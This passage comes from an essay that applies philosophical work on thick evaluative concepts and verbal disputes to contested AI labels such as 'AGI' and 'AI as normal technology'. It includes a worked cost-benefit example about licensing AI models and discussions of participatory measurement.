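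Alexandrova turns Nagel's distinction into a formula, "If T is operationalized as O, then C", where T is the thick concept, O is a measurable definition, and C is the finding. For example, psychologists have reported that happiness is not always good for well-being. In the conditional form, the claim is that if well-being means functioning well in many areas over a whole life, happiness can impede it. A hedonist, who thinks well-being is happiness, can accept this conditional claim without changing their view of well-being.

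The formula does the same for AGI. If AGI is defined as AI with an open-ended range of abilities, then it existed by 2023. If it is defined as in OpenAI's charter, then nobody had shown by September 2026 that it existed. Both statements can be true, and OpenAI's president and his harshest critic could accept both. Alexandrova rejects the formula as a solution because somebody still has to choose the definition O, and that choice is a value judgment.

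Nagel held that claims about means and ends are also free of values, so recommendations can be taken apart in the same way. Suppose a man who needs a car can borrow the money from a bank or from friends. He will choose the bank because he hates owing his friends money, but either loan would get him the car. Similarly, whether a licensing law would delay the strongest models by a year doesn't depend on whether a delay would be welcome.

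### Barring the word

Before two people test their claims, it helps to know whether they disagree at all. William James once settled an argument about a man who circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Everyone agreed on where the man and the squirrel had been, but not on whether the man had gone around the squirrel. James pointed out that the answer depends on what "going around" means. The man has gone around the squirrel if it means being north, then east, then south, then west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it.

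David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. To detect one, he recommends a "method of elimination":

- Bar the disputed word.
- Look for a sentence, in the vocabulary that remains, that the parties still disagree about and that was part of their original quarrel.
- If they find one, they have a real disagreement, and can get on with it. If they can't, the quarrel was almost certainly about the word.

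People who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer will still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife if they stop using the word "murderer", but a dispute about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left in it once the word "planet" is barred. Many disputes are partly verbal, and barring the disputed word shows which part is worth keeping. If the restated dispute contains another suspicious word, the parties can bar that too.

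For questions like "What is X?", Chalmers suggests numbering the rival definitions. AGI-1 might be AI with an open-ended range of abilities, and AGI-2 might be AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. An enthusiast and a skeptic can then agree that GPT-6 Astra is AGI-1 and ask whether it is AGI-2 by comparing it with accountants and paralegals. If they agree on that too, the only question left is which definition is "really" AGI. Chalmers thinks this question has no substance unless the word itself matters. He would rather ask what people want to use the concept for. There was little reason to expect one definition to serve both of the purposes that "AGI" had in OpenAI's documents. In the company's charter, it was supposed to mark the point at which a race had become too dangerous to continue. In the contract with Microsoft, it marked the point at which the technology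 was too important for one company to have special rights to it.

In *Taboo Your Words*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) gives similar advice, which he names after a party game in which players describe something without using the obvious words. He prefers to do without definitions, while Chalmers allows numbered ones. Yudkowsky tells people to describe what they would observe and how the thing works inside, without using the word, its short synonyms or an invented replacement. By this rule, Amodei's switch from "AGI" to "powerful AI" made nothing clearer, but it helped a lot that he specified a system that could work alone for days or weeks.

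Yudkowsky also noticed that a shared word can hide disagreement as easily as create it. He guessed that if someone asked a group of futurists whether artificial intelligence would arrive within thirty years, at least half would say yes and congratulate each other on agreeing. If they had to describe what they expected without using the term, they might find that they expected different things. The many economists who signed a call to prepare for "transformative AI" could test their agreement in the same way.

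In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, a reader called PK applied the method to Yudkowsky's own vocabulary. PK asked for an explanation of "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for AI that would be reliably good for humanity, without "friendly" or any synonym. Another reader offered a process that moves the universe toward "shared strong attractors in human high-level reflective aspiration". The phrase is badly written, but it was useful because someone promptly pointed out that it assumed there are shared attractors, meaning that human beings would want roughly the same things if they thought hard enough. Many people who like the sound of friendly AI would dispute that. PK then asked what the attractors were, and Yudkowsky answered that the method can't get anyone across "a gap of months in an hour".

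Chalmers gives two more limits. First, a word sometimes matters in its own right, as it does in a contract or a statute, or when a community's decision to call something "torture" changes how people treat it. Until April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI couldn't ignore the question of what counted as AGI, because their agreement depended on it. Second, a few words may be so basic that no others can replace them. If "good" were the only moral word in a language, barring it would stop people from expressing a moral disagreement but wouldn't resolve it. Disputants who keep barring words in an argument about AI will probably arrive at a phrase like "worth the risk", and they should stop there because they have found the value judgment.

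### "AGI has arrived, and nothing need be done"

Both methods assume that a speaker can remove the recommendation from a label and keep the description. This is harder if the recommendation is part of what the word means, because a speaker who removes it is then talking about something else. Philosophers disagree about the same point for words like "lewd". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely accepted view is that disapproval is part of the meaning of "lewd", so someone who calls a show lewd but not in any way bad contradicts herself.

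Pekka Väyrynen, in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), argues that the disapproval conveyed by "lewd" comes from how people use the word. The people who use it mostly disapprove of sexual display, and everybody knows this. So when someone calls a show lewd, listeners take her to disapprove, although she has only described it. Väyrynen points out that listeners hear the disapproval even in "Is the show lewd?" and "The show isn't lewd", though neither calls the show lewd. He also thinks the right context can remove the disapproval, as when someone complains that this year's carnival was fun but not lewd and hopes next year's will be.

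In a review of the book, Bedke (2014) wasn't sure that such sentences are proper English, and wondered why the disapproval is so hard to cancel if it isn't part of the meaning. Kyle argues in *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?* that many, if not all, thick concepts entail evaluations. Some experimental evidence supports this view. In *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, Willemsen and Reuter (2021) had 779 people read sentences in which a speaker said something and then took back part of what it conveyed, and rate from 1 to 9 how far the speaker contradicted herself.

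| What the speaker took back | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the meaning | It's a couch, but I'm not saying it's furniture | 7.3 |
| Blame conveyed by a negative thick word | She is rude, but I'm not saying anything negative about her | 7.2–7.3 |
| Praise conveyed by a positive thick word | She is friendly, but I'm not saying anything positive about her | 6.0–6.2 |
| A hint that depends on the situation | The chocolate is good value, but I'm not saying we should buy it | 2.7 |

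Willemsen and Reuter conclude that their results favor the view that evaluation is part of what thick words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that they tested only blunt retractions, not the roundabout kind in the carnival example, where Väyrynen expects his view to do well.

Description and recommendation look much easier to separate in AI labels than in "rude". Consider "AGI has arrived, and nothing need be done." The sentence sounds complacent, and it would be strange coming from a laboratory that had promised to change course when AGI was near, but it isn't contradictory. None of the four main definitions of AGI includes what anyone should do, and a person who thinks AGI arrived in 2023 could say the sentence calmly. As with the remark about the chocolate, listeners might expect a recommendation, but the speaker declines to make it. Nobody in the experiment rated the AGI sentence,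 so this is a judgment about English that readers can check against their own.

Väyrynen's account explains why listeners hear a recommendation in "AGI". For years, most people who talked about AGI thought its arrival would require an enormous response, so listeners learned to expect one. If companies keep announcing AGI and nothing follows, listeners will presumably stop expecting one. The sense that AGI is *important* is harder to remove, since even someone who says "AGI hasn't arrived" suggests that it will matter when it does.

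"Normal technology" does worse on this test. The sentence "AI is normal technology, and governments should take drastic measures to control it" is consistent in everyday English, since dynamite is a normal technology and governments restrict who can buy it. But it contradicts itself if the phrase is used as Narayanan and Kapoor use it, because they say that calling AI normal technology is partly a prescription against such measures. A reader who wants to accept their forecast and question their policy first has to separate the two.

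### "AI is normal technology" in pieces

Two words need to be removed from the sentence "AI is normal technology, so drastic intervention is unwarranted": "normal", because it is the label in dispute, and "drastic", because it already suggests that the intervention is excessive. If the intervention is, for example, a nonproliferation law that limits who may train or download the most capable models, the sentence then becomes at least five claims.

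| Claim | Kind | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| People can control today's AI systems with audits, monitoring and restricted access | Description | Safety tests and records of incidents |
| AI will change society over decades, and those controls will go on working | Prediction | Adoption and productivity figures, and incidents, as the years pass |
| If so, the law would do considerable harm, by concentrating power and slowing useful work | Prediction about a policy | The history of similar restrictions |
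| If not, the law would prevent only a limited amount of harm | Prediction about a policy | How quickly rivals catch up, and whether anyone can enforce the law |
| The chance of preventing that harm isn't worth the harm the law would do | Bridge premise | Argument, and in a democracy, votes |

The original sentence includes the conclusion and, more or less, the first two claims, but the conclusion depends mostly on the three claims the sentence leaves out. A person could accept the first two as the most likely outcome and still want the law, just as a homeowner who doesn't expect a fire can still buy insurance.

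Nagel gives the example of an experimenter who tests a fresh batch of medicine by feeding small amounts to a hundred guinea pigs. Three become gravely ill. The medicine may be toxic, or the illnesses may be due to chance. If he wrongly passes the batch, patients may die, and if he wrongly destroys it, the manufacturer loses money. Statistics can give him a rule for deciding only after he has said how much worse one mistake is than the other. His answer changes how much evidence he needs, but not what happened to the guinea pigs.

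For the law on AI models, let *p* be the probability that AI is not normal, meaning that the second claim in the table is false. Let *L* be the loss that the law would avert in that case, after subtracting the law's own costs, and let *C* be what the law would cost if AI is normal. The expected benefit of the law is *p* × *L*, and its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. The law is worthwhile when the benefit is larger, which works out as

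*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Now suppose Maria and Tom agree that there is a 5% chance that AI isn't normal and that the law's burden is 10, in whatever units they both accept. The numbers are invented.

| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that AI is not normal (*p*) | 5% | 5% |
| Cost of the law if AI is normal (*C*) | 10 | 10 |
| Loss the law would avert if it isn't (*L*) | 1,000 | 40 |
| Expected benefit | 50 | 2 |
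| Expected cost | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Probability needed to justify the law | About 1% | 20% |

Maria should support the law and Tom should oppose it, although they agree exactly about how likely AI is to be normal. Both would truthfully say that AI is probably a normal technology. If the chance that AI is abnormal is 5%, the law is worth passing only if *L* is more than 19 times *C*. People with different forecasts can also vote the same way. Someone who thought AI was 60% likely to be abnormal would vote with Maria if he shared her other numbers.

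Maria and Tom could have the same values and still reach different figures for *L*, because *L* combines how bad a catastrophe would be with how likely the law is to prevent it. They may both put the catastrophe at 10,000. Maria thinks the law has a 10% chance of preventing it, which gives her 1,000. Narayanan and Kapoor have persuaded Tom that rivals catch up within months and nobody can enforce such limits for long, so he puts the chance at 0.4%, which gives him 40. In that case they agree about AI and about what matters, and disagree about enforcement.

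*C* also needs to be broken into parts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that resilience requires governments to get better at the normal process of making policy, and that this matters for future technologies and for democracy as well as for AI. If an extraordinary law lets governments put that work off, the delay counts toward *C*. The delay would do harm even if AI turned out to be dangerous, so it should also be subtracted from *L*.

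The formula leaves out a great deal. It allows only two possibilities, but AI might be normal in offices and abnormal in the hands of hackers, which is roughly Derek Thompson's view. It treats the law as a single decision made today, although a government could start with a more modest measure and wait to learn more. It gives no weight to reducing uncertainty, which Narayanan and Kapoor want to be a major goal of policy. It also adds up harms regardless of who suffers them, and it doesn't address whether a state may restrict people's freedom because of a belief that many of them reasonably reject.

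Enormous losses create a different problem. If Maria raised *L* to a million, the threshold would fall to about 0.001%, and almost any frightening story would justify almost any law. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this by declining to put a number on *p*. That doesn't quite free them from the formula, because it can also be used to infer limits on *p* from someone's position on the law. Anyone who accepts the formula and Maria's values for *C* and *L* but still opposes the law is acting as if *p* were below 1%, whether or not they say so.

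These gaps don't justify going back to the label, which has the same gaps and also leaves out the numbers. Once the claims are separated, Maria and Tom at least know what evidence to look for. If Tom doubts enforcement, a working inspection scheme in one or two countries should raise his *L*. Maria's should fall if rivals copy a restricted model within weeks. It would take experiments to find out whether real opponents change their minds this way.

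## The case for keeping the values in and choosing them openly

Maria and Tom can compare their estimates only after somebody has decided what counts as a loss. Measuring AI can't settle whether people have lost anything when their craft dies out but they all find better-paid work. Nagel would have Maria and Tom settle that question separately and keep it out of the factual argument. His opponents think that judgments like this come up at every stage of studying anything people care about, so it is better to make them openly than to keep trying to remove them. Some go further and hold that certain concepts lose their purpose without the values they contain.

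### An outsider and the word "chaste"

John McDowell gave the best-known argument for this stronger view in 1981. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* illustrates it with a visitor to a community that uses "chaste" as praise. She has no sympathy for the sexual morality behind the word and can't imagine sharing it. If "chaste" were a neutral description with approval attached, she could ignore the approval, learn the description from examples and predict whom the community would call chaste. McDowell thinks she would get new cases wrong, such as whether a widow who dances all night and goes home alone is chaste. Insiders can tell because they know what they admire. On his view, chaste people have nothing else in common that would let an outsider pick them out.

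R. M. Hare thought the visitor could learn whom the word "chaste" covers. People can use it in scare quotes and mean only the descriptive part, which suggests that some neutral concept covers the same people. She could learn that concept by noticing how new cases resemble old ones. McDowell's followers reply that the resemblances are themselves matters of value, so the two sides still disagree about what the argument was meant to prove. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* argues that general factors, not specific to evaluation, can explain why neutral descriptions seem to fall short. "Game", for example, is also hard to define in other words, though it isn't a term of praise.

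Even if the visitor fails, someone else may be able to separate the description from the evaluation. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, considers the word "tactful". Suppose it means "good because of certain features that have to do with concern for other people's feelings", without specifying which features. A visitor who can't tell which features make an action good will misapply the word, yet the descriptive and evaluative parts of this definition are easy to tell apart. Roberts concludes that the argument defeats only the simplest theories, in which the description alone determines what a word covers.

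### Values in the definition

McDowell's argument is about applying a word, but values can also enter earlier, when somebody chooses a definition. Massey and Denton chose their definition of hypersegregation partly on the basis of values, yet the same unsympathetic visitor could apply it perfectly with census data.

Alexandrova's idea of a mixed claim covers cases like this. A hypothesis is mixed if it meets two conditions:

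- it is an empirical hypothesis about a cause or a statistical relationship;
- the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgment about the nature of that variable ("prudential" means concerned with what is good for a person).

One of her examples is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being." It is an empirical question whether long commutes lower well-being or the people who make them were less happy to begin with. The value judgment is in defining well-being as, say, life satisfaction rather than pleasant feelings. "AGI will raise unemployment" is mixed in the same way if the definition of AGI depends on a judgment about which abilities or kinds of work matter.

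Nagel's defenders would rewrite such claims as conditionals that begin "If AGI means this". Alexandrova considers three ways they might choose the definition and rejects them all. One is to use the standard of the community being studied. She rejects this because people in a single community disagree about what makes a life go well, and any rule for resolving their disagreement is itself a value judgment.

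Nobody can avoid choosing among standards by testing them all, because there are too many. Psychologists mostly use three conceptions of well-being, but philosophers and religious thinkers have proposed many others, including knowledge of God and a meditative state. Similarly, comparing GPT-6 Astra with four definitions of AGI is more informative than comparing it with one, but someone still has to choose the four.

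The most likely proposal is to have philosophers or voters choose the definition and scientists do the rest. Alexandrova replies that researchers still have to make value choices once they have a definition. A researcher who thinks of divorce only as a loss will study the shock and loneliness right after it, while one who thinks of it as a transformation will also study how people cope years later. Likewise, anyone testing whether Astra outperforms accountants has to decide whether one disastrous error in a hundred tax returns outweighs finishing the other ninety-nine faster.

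A laboratory could keep an ethicist on hand for these decisions. Alexandrova objects mainly that this would waste what scientists have learned about values from studying the facts. Developmental psychologists, for example, consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being because they know what happens to orphans in institutions. Nagel could answer that the psychologists discovered only what happens to the orphans, and then judged it bad as anyone would. That seems right about the worst orphanages, but it is less convincing about subtler questions, such as how much independence is good for a six-year-old. People who have watched thousands of children probably judge such questions better than people who haven't.

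### Imposition and inattention

Alexandrova names two dangers of mixed claims. "Imposition" occurs when researchers build in a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. For example, a group of eminent economists and psychologists proposed measuring a nation's well-being by its citizens' average balance of positive over negative emotions. Citizens who also care about kindness, trust or justice could fairly object. "Inattention" occurs when researchers don't notice that they are making a value judgment. For example, an economist at the British Treasury told a civil servant that "cost–benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

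Her three rules are meant to guard against both, while still allowing evidence to count against a mixed claim once its definition is fixed. Researchers should first identify the value judgments in their methods and measures, and acknowledge that other people would make different ones. One sentence in a paper is sometimes enough to do this.

Researchers should then check whether their result holds under different views of those values. A good measure of child well-being may work under every major theory of well-being, because it tracks conditions that help children grow up healthier, happier and better connected to other people. But whether higher incomes raise well-being depends on whether well-being means how people rate their lives or how they feel from day to day. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found in 2010 that a high income improves the first but not the second.

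If a result doesn't survive, researchers should consult the people concerned. Between 2010 and 2012, Britain's Office for National Statistics published draft measures of national well-being and asked the public whether they were complete and whether the balance between objective and subjective measures was about right. The final version includes happiness, life satisfaction, a sense of meaning, life expectancy and educational achievement. Alexandrova thinks the values behind this measure have arguably passed her kind of test. But the office settled the experts' disputes partly by including as many items as it practically could, which postponed the hardest choice. Anyone who wants a single number still has to decide how many years of life expectancy are worth a point of happiness.

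She proposes deliberative polls on the values behind mixed claims, drawing on political scientists' experiments and on efforts to give the public a say in science. Experts brief a small group, and a moderator then leads it through the options. The group would include scholars with different theories, the researchers doing the measuring, the officials who will use the results and a representative sample of the people affected. She concedes that such polls are expensive and might not work.

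### A charity defines "thriving"

In *Democratising Measurement*, Alexandrova and Fabian (2022) describe an attempt to choose values openly. They think researchers who study a thick concept have three options: turn it into a technical term, make the value judgment themselves, or make it through a legitimate political process. A technical term is fine for highly theoretical work, and researchers can reasonably decide for themselves when the result holds under any definition. Research close to policy or law needs the political process, because officials may use the definition to change people's lives. By this standard, OpenAI and Microsoft chose badly when they defined AGI by profits of about $100 billion, because they turned a concept that was supposed to protect humanity's interests into a technical term.

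The authors' own preference is "coproduction", in which researchers share power over the definition with the people who will use it or live with it, and draw on what each group knows best. They tried it with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity that wanted to know whether it was helping its clients to thrive. The process had five stages:

1. A survey in the charity's newsletter asked clients what thriving meant to them and what other people misunderstood about it. It received 1,550 responses.
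2. A working group brought together people who had experienced sudden financial insecurity, the charity's staff and academics, in equal numbers. Each member interviewed at least one person from each of the other two groups, making 23 interviews in all.
3. The academics analyzed the interviews for themes, and the whole group debated and revised the results until it agreed on a preliminary theory.
4. The charity's board commented on the theory, and then 12 more people with experience of hardship joined the group for a workshop to scrutinize it.
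5. The charity sent the final report to its newsletter readers and asked for their endorsement.

The organizers paid participants the equivalent of the London living wage and planned to credit them as co-authors. The chair also wrote a "social contract" to stop anyone from dominating the discussion.

The charity had practical reasons for wanting its own measure. Some academic questionnaires were too burdensome for a person desperately seeking money, and others barely registered the difference its help made. But when Alexandrova and Fabian wrote, the group had only a theory of thriving and some possible survey questions. It had no validated scale, and no rival definition written by experts alone to compare with its own. Most of the suggestions at the workshop concerned wording, perhaps because the working group had understood its clients well, or because people find it hard to challenge a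 theory that is nearly finished. The study shows that coproduction is possible on this scale, but whether it leads to better measurements is still unknown.

### Intelligence tests for people and machines

AI researchers were already using a thick concept, "intelligence", before anyone coined "AGI". *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) argues that calling people intelligent praises them while describing what they can do, and that values therefore enter both IQ tests and the benchmarks researchers use to compare AI models. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first IQ test in 1905 to help schools identify children with learning difficulties, and that purpose influenced which abilities they tested. Later psychologists hoped to avoid arguing about which abilities matter by defining intelligence statistically, as whatever hidden factor best explains why people who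 do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But someone still has to choose the tests and decide whether the factor should predict school grades, earnings or health.

A test can also help produce the results it predicts. If a school gives more attention to children with high scores, those children will probably do better later, and the test will seem to have measured something deep. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li suspect that AI benchmarks work in a similar way. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, a once-popular language benchmark, required a model to match sequences of text. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, are especially good at this. Their success on the benchmark may have drawn money and researchers away from other designs, though nobody knows how those designs would have done with the same investment.

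Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li recommend that benchmark designers document their value judgments, and they praise the HELM benchmark for treating its choice of tasks as contestable. Their argument needs qualifying, because choosing what to measure doesn't by itself make a result value-laden in Alexandrova's sense. "This program beats the world champion" is a plain fact even if the researcher studies chess because she loves it. Values enter the result when somebody averages eight chosen tasks and calls the score "general language understanding".

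Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, extend the argument to AGI, which they also consider a thick concept. They find that its definitions reflect competing visions of the future. Many researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. Engineers who build to that definition will get machines that are very good at carrying out instructions. If intelligence also included working out which goals are worth pursuing, engineers might aim for machines that could object to their instructions. Many people would find that alarming, which supports the point that choosing a definition involves values. Most definitions also compare a machine with one person. A laboratory that wanted to match the intelligence of a whole community might build something quite different.

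Even the most careful definitions contain such choices. *Levels of AGI* is meant to provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the best language for assessing risks may not be the best one for measuring progress, and that the paper leaves out physical tasks without explaining why. Similarly, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that current models had already achieved "the most important parts" of AGI. They acknowledged that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to the facts, but didn't explain why these abilities were less important.

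### The three rules and OpenAI's charter

The definition in OpenAI's charter, under which AGI must outperform people at most economically valuable work, shows how Alexandrova's rules would apply. Its most obvious value judgment is that paid work is what counts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that OpenAI is unusually explicit about this but still treats other work as less valuable. A machine that was very bad at caring for babies and dying parents could qualify as AGI if relatives did most of that work for free. The word "outperform" involves a less obvious judgment, because an employer and a patient may disagree about what makes a good nurse.

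We can check whether a claim holds despite disagreement about these values by imagining a model that does all office work better than people but no other work. If office work accounts for 60% of wages but only 45% of paid hours, and people spend as many hours on unpaid work as on paid work, then the model does 60% of valuable work measured by wages, 45% measured by paid hours, and 22.5% measured by all hours. It does most of the work, and so counts as AGI, only when work is measured by wages. By that measure, the claim "AGI can do the work that fills most people's days" is false. If AGI had to do most of the paid and unpaid hours, the same claim would be true almost by definition. "More computing power brings AGI closer" probably holds whichever measure is used, so people could keep using that claim without agreeing on a measure.

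For claims that don't hold up, the last rule would require OpenAI to consult other people, including economists, the researchers who run the tests, the officials who rely on them, workers, and people who look after relatives without pay. They could start with the British statisticians' question, whether the proposed measure gives a complete picture, and might also ask what the definition is for. If it is meant to decide when OpenAI stops racing its rivals, someone worried about biological weapons would want it to depend on the risk of such weapons, whatever share of wages the model could earn.

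### Are the four labels really thick?

If a label is thick only in a loose sense, people may still be able to remove its values. *A demanding test for thickly evaluative concepts in science*, a paper presented to the British Society for the Philosophy of Science in July 2024, uses a stricter sense, in which a concept is thick only if no analysis can divide it into a purely descriptive part and a general evaluation such as "good" or "bad". The paper applies this test to "invasive species". American policy defines one as an alien species whose introduction causes, or is likely to cause, economic or environmental harm or harm to human health. The European Union's definition refers to adverse effects on biodiversity. The paper concludes that the harm can't be separated out, so "invasive species" is thick in this sense. If it could be, biologists could use a value-free substitute and leave the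 evaluative concept to policymakers.

Defining an invasive species neutrally, as an "alien species that spreads quickly", would include harmless plants and leave out a pest that spreads slowly but ruins a forest.

McDowell's outsider is a rough test of whether an AI label meets this standard. If she can apply the label correctly without sharing anyone's values, a neutral substitute is available and the label is almost certainly not thick in the strict sense. If she can't, the test doesn't settle the question, because Roberts showed that people can sometimes divide a concept that an outsider would misapply.

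| Label | Could the outsider apply it? | Strictly thick? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | Yes, once somebody tells her how to count the work | No |
| AGI as having "the most important parts" of intelligence | Only if she knows what its users consider important | Possibly |
| Transformative AI, by Karnofsky's jobs condition | Yes, from employment and wage figures for 2016 | No |
| Radically transformative AI, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define it | Only with some view of human progress and well-being | Possibly |
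| Frontier model in California's law | Yes, by counting operations | No |
| Frontier model as Anderljung and colleagues define it | Only if she can judge which capabilities are "sufficiently dangerous" | Possibly |
| Normal technology | There is nothing for her to sort | No |

"Normal technology" differs from the other labels. Narayanan and Kapoor don't sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones, so there are no new cases where the outsider would have to predict whether the label applies. They also state their prescription separately from their description. The label is closely associated with a policy, but it isn't a thick term like "cruel".

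Lawmakers can sometimes keep harm out of the definition of a term, which the paper on invasive species says biologists can't do. California's legislators defined "frontier model" by a count of computing operations and defined the harm separately. This made the definition less accurate, because a count of operations, like the speed at which a plant spreads, is only a rough guide to harm.

The strong view that values can't be removed is wrong for most working definitions of the four labels, but Alexandrova's case for choosing the values openly doesn't depend on that view. A claim is mixed if a value judgment went into the definition it uses, even if someone could later apply that definition mechanically. Her first rule may matter most for definitions that look neutral, because readers can't tell from a number such as 10²⁶ that anybody made a judgment.

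### Whom to ask about a worldwide technology

The rule about consulting people is much harder to follow for AI than for a charity. If AGI would affect almost everyone, almost everyone has a claim to be heard. Alexandrova and Fabian acknowledge that coproduction may not suit national or international statistics, where the people affected are many and varied and the measures have no single purpose.

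Because some questions about AI require expertise, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest relying on elected representatives or citizens' assemblies instead of holding a referendum on every question. In a citizens' assembly, a selected group of ordinary people debates an issue to inform politicians and the public. Both options work best within a country, since no parliament or national assembly represents the whole world. A random sample of 150 of the world's people would include only about six Americans, and the American government and OpenAI seem very unlikely to accept its definitions.

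Existing international bodies don't solve the problem either. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite research finding that developed countries supplied 89% of the government reviews of the United Nations climate panel's summary for policymakers. Publishing the reasons behind each choice didn't help most other countries much, because proposing an alternative took specialist knowledge of carbon accounting. A public consultation on AI benchmarks could easily have the same problem. It could also become public relations, especially if an AI company paid for it and chose whom to invite. Alexandrova and Fabian admit that participatory projects in general carry this risk.

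The charity, its clients and the academics all wanted the clients to thrive and disagreed only about what that involved. But people consulted about AGI may not want anyone to build it, however well the consultation is organized, and anyone who opposes building it has little reason to help choose between wages and hours.

Consultation is more promising where a definition is used for a limited purpose. A hospital deciding whether an AI system is good enough to read scans unsupervised could bring together patients, radiologists, managers and the people who test the system, in a process about the size of the one at Turn2us. They could decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed tumor without agreeing on whether any system is AGI.

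## The case for treating the choice of label as a political act

Nobody has brought people together to decide what "AGI" means, as that hospital could for its scans, so people are settling the question through how they use the word with each other. Somebody who calls a model AGI, or calls AI normal, is therefore describing it and also trying to get other people to use the same label, because of how they will act once they do. Some writers who see labels this way want everyone to argue openly about which ones to use. Others think that certain labels stay vague because someone benefits from the vagueness, and would rather get rid of them.

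### Is the chili spicy?

In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, the philosophers Plunkett and Sundell (2013) describe two cooks, Oscar and Callie, who have just tasted their chili. Oscar says it's spicy, and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, and no fact settles how hot a dish has to be to count as spicy, so both can be right by different thresholds. They still disagree about whether they should use "spicy" in a way that covers this chili. The choice matters because cooks tend to stop seasoning a dish once they have agreed to call it spicy. Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of dispute, in which people argue about how to use a word by using it, a metalinguistic negotiation.

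Telling someone about local usage is different. Suppose a visitor at a party asks what counts as tall in this country, and the host looks at the physicist Richard Feynman and says, "Feynman is tall." If another guest objects, one of them is wrong about how people there use the word. Oscar and Callie have no such custom to be wrong about. AGI is more like the chili, because researchers have never agreed on a usage that anyone could report. A person who says "that isn't what AGI means" is usually proposing how the term should be used, though she may sound as if she is correcting a mistake.

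People also negotiate the meanings of words that aren't a matter of degree. The philosopher Peter Ludlow once heard a heated radio debate about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. The debaters all knew what Secretariat had won, and probably disagreed about whether a horse deserves that sort of praise.

More is at stake when people argue over whether waterboarding is torture. The United Nations definition covers severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to get information or to punish. The US Justice Department once required pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant bodily function. Two people using these different definitions can disagree about whether waterboarding is torture and both speak truly. But governments have signed treaties against torture, so whoever defines the word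 greatly influences what interrogators may do. Chalmers recommends barring disputed words but makes an exception for cases like this one. Someone who gives up the word "torture" and talks only about degrees of pain lets the people who still use it decide what the treaties forbid.

Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that these negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. For example, two people who both accept the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter can disagree bitterly over whether anyone should build it, without having anything to negotiate about the word. Two editors can also haggle over the glossary entry for "AGI" and agree about everything else. So a quarrel over a word doesn't by itself show what the parties care about. Plunkett and Sundell would probably accept this, because they distinguish what a dispute is about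 from why people have it. In another of their examples, Martha and George argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to buy a car together.

### What the AI disputes are for

Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. In remarks that Siegler quotes, he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the era had begun. His claim resembles Oscar's remark about the chili. A skeptic who answers that AGI hasn't arrived can accept all of GPT-6 Astra's test scores and still disagree with Brockman, because each of them is recommending a threshold for what counts as AGI.

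It is less clear what anyone would do differently if Brockman won the argument over the label. *AGI is not a milestone*, which Kapoor and Narayanan published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, argued that a company's declaration of AGI "is not an actionable event" and has no implications for businesses, developers, policymakers or safety. That was wrong about at least one business at the time, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology still depended on AGI. It has been much closer to right since the companies dropped that clause, and the remaining effect of a declaration is publicity. Siegler concludes that Brockman is treating AGI as a marketing term and, with some sarcasm, that there is no downside to doing so. If so, the practical question is whether customers, investors and officials should treat September 2026 as a turning point.

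In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd says the point of definitions is to help people identify important concepts. On one demanding definition, an AI counts as AGI only if you would rather hire it than a person for almost any job, and he thinks the models of early 2026 clearly fell short. But he doesn't mind if a reader calls one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, an AGI anyway. Because he states the definition along with his verdict, a reader can reject either one.

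The label "normal technology" works in a similar way. Plunkett and Sundell mention the American "war" on drugs, where both sides can know exactly what the policies are and still care a great deal about the word, because "war" suggests a need for soldiers rather than doctors and social workers. Calling AI "normal" likewise suggests that officials should use the agencies and courts they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor's title, "AI *as* Normal Technology", reads as a proposal about how to treat AI, and the AI Futures Project also used "as" when it replied that AI was profoundly abnormal. The choice of word is only part of their dispute, though. The AI Futures Project also expects AI to start improving itself within ten years, and whether that happens doesn't depend on what AI is called.

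An open argument about a label would ask what people will do if they adopt it, such as whether "normal" would help a hospital regulator do her job or lull an official who should be worrying about pathogens. These are good questions, but a person who chooses words for their effects may end up calling AI normal to keep people calm, or calling it AGI to make them take notice, without believing that either label fits. Oscar can't mislead Callie about the chili in this way because she has tasted it. Most people who hear that AGI has arrived haven't examined the system themselves, so they will take the announcement as a factual report about the machine.

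### A worldview that comes whole

Narayanan and Kapoor also have a reason for not wanting critics to examine the parts of their label separately. They regard their vocabulary, assumptions, predictions and possibly values as a worldview whose parts support one another. In their view, a critic who judges one sentence in isolation, by her own assumptions, will misrepresent it. They conclude in two headings of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to find a "middle ground" with the *AI 2027* scenario, and hard to understand one worldview when you are committed to another.

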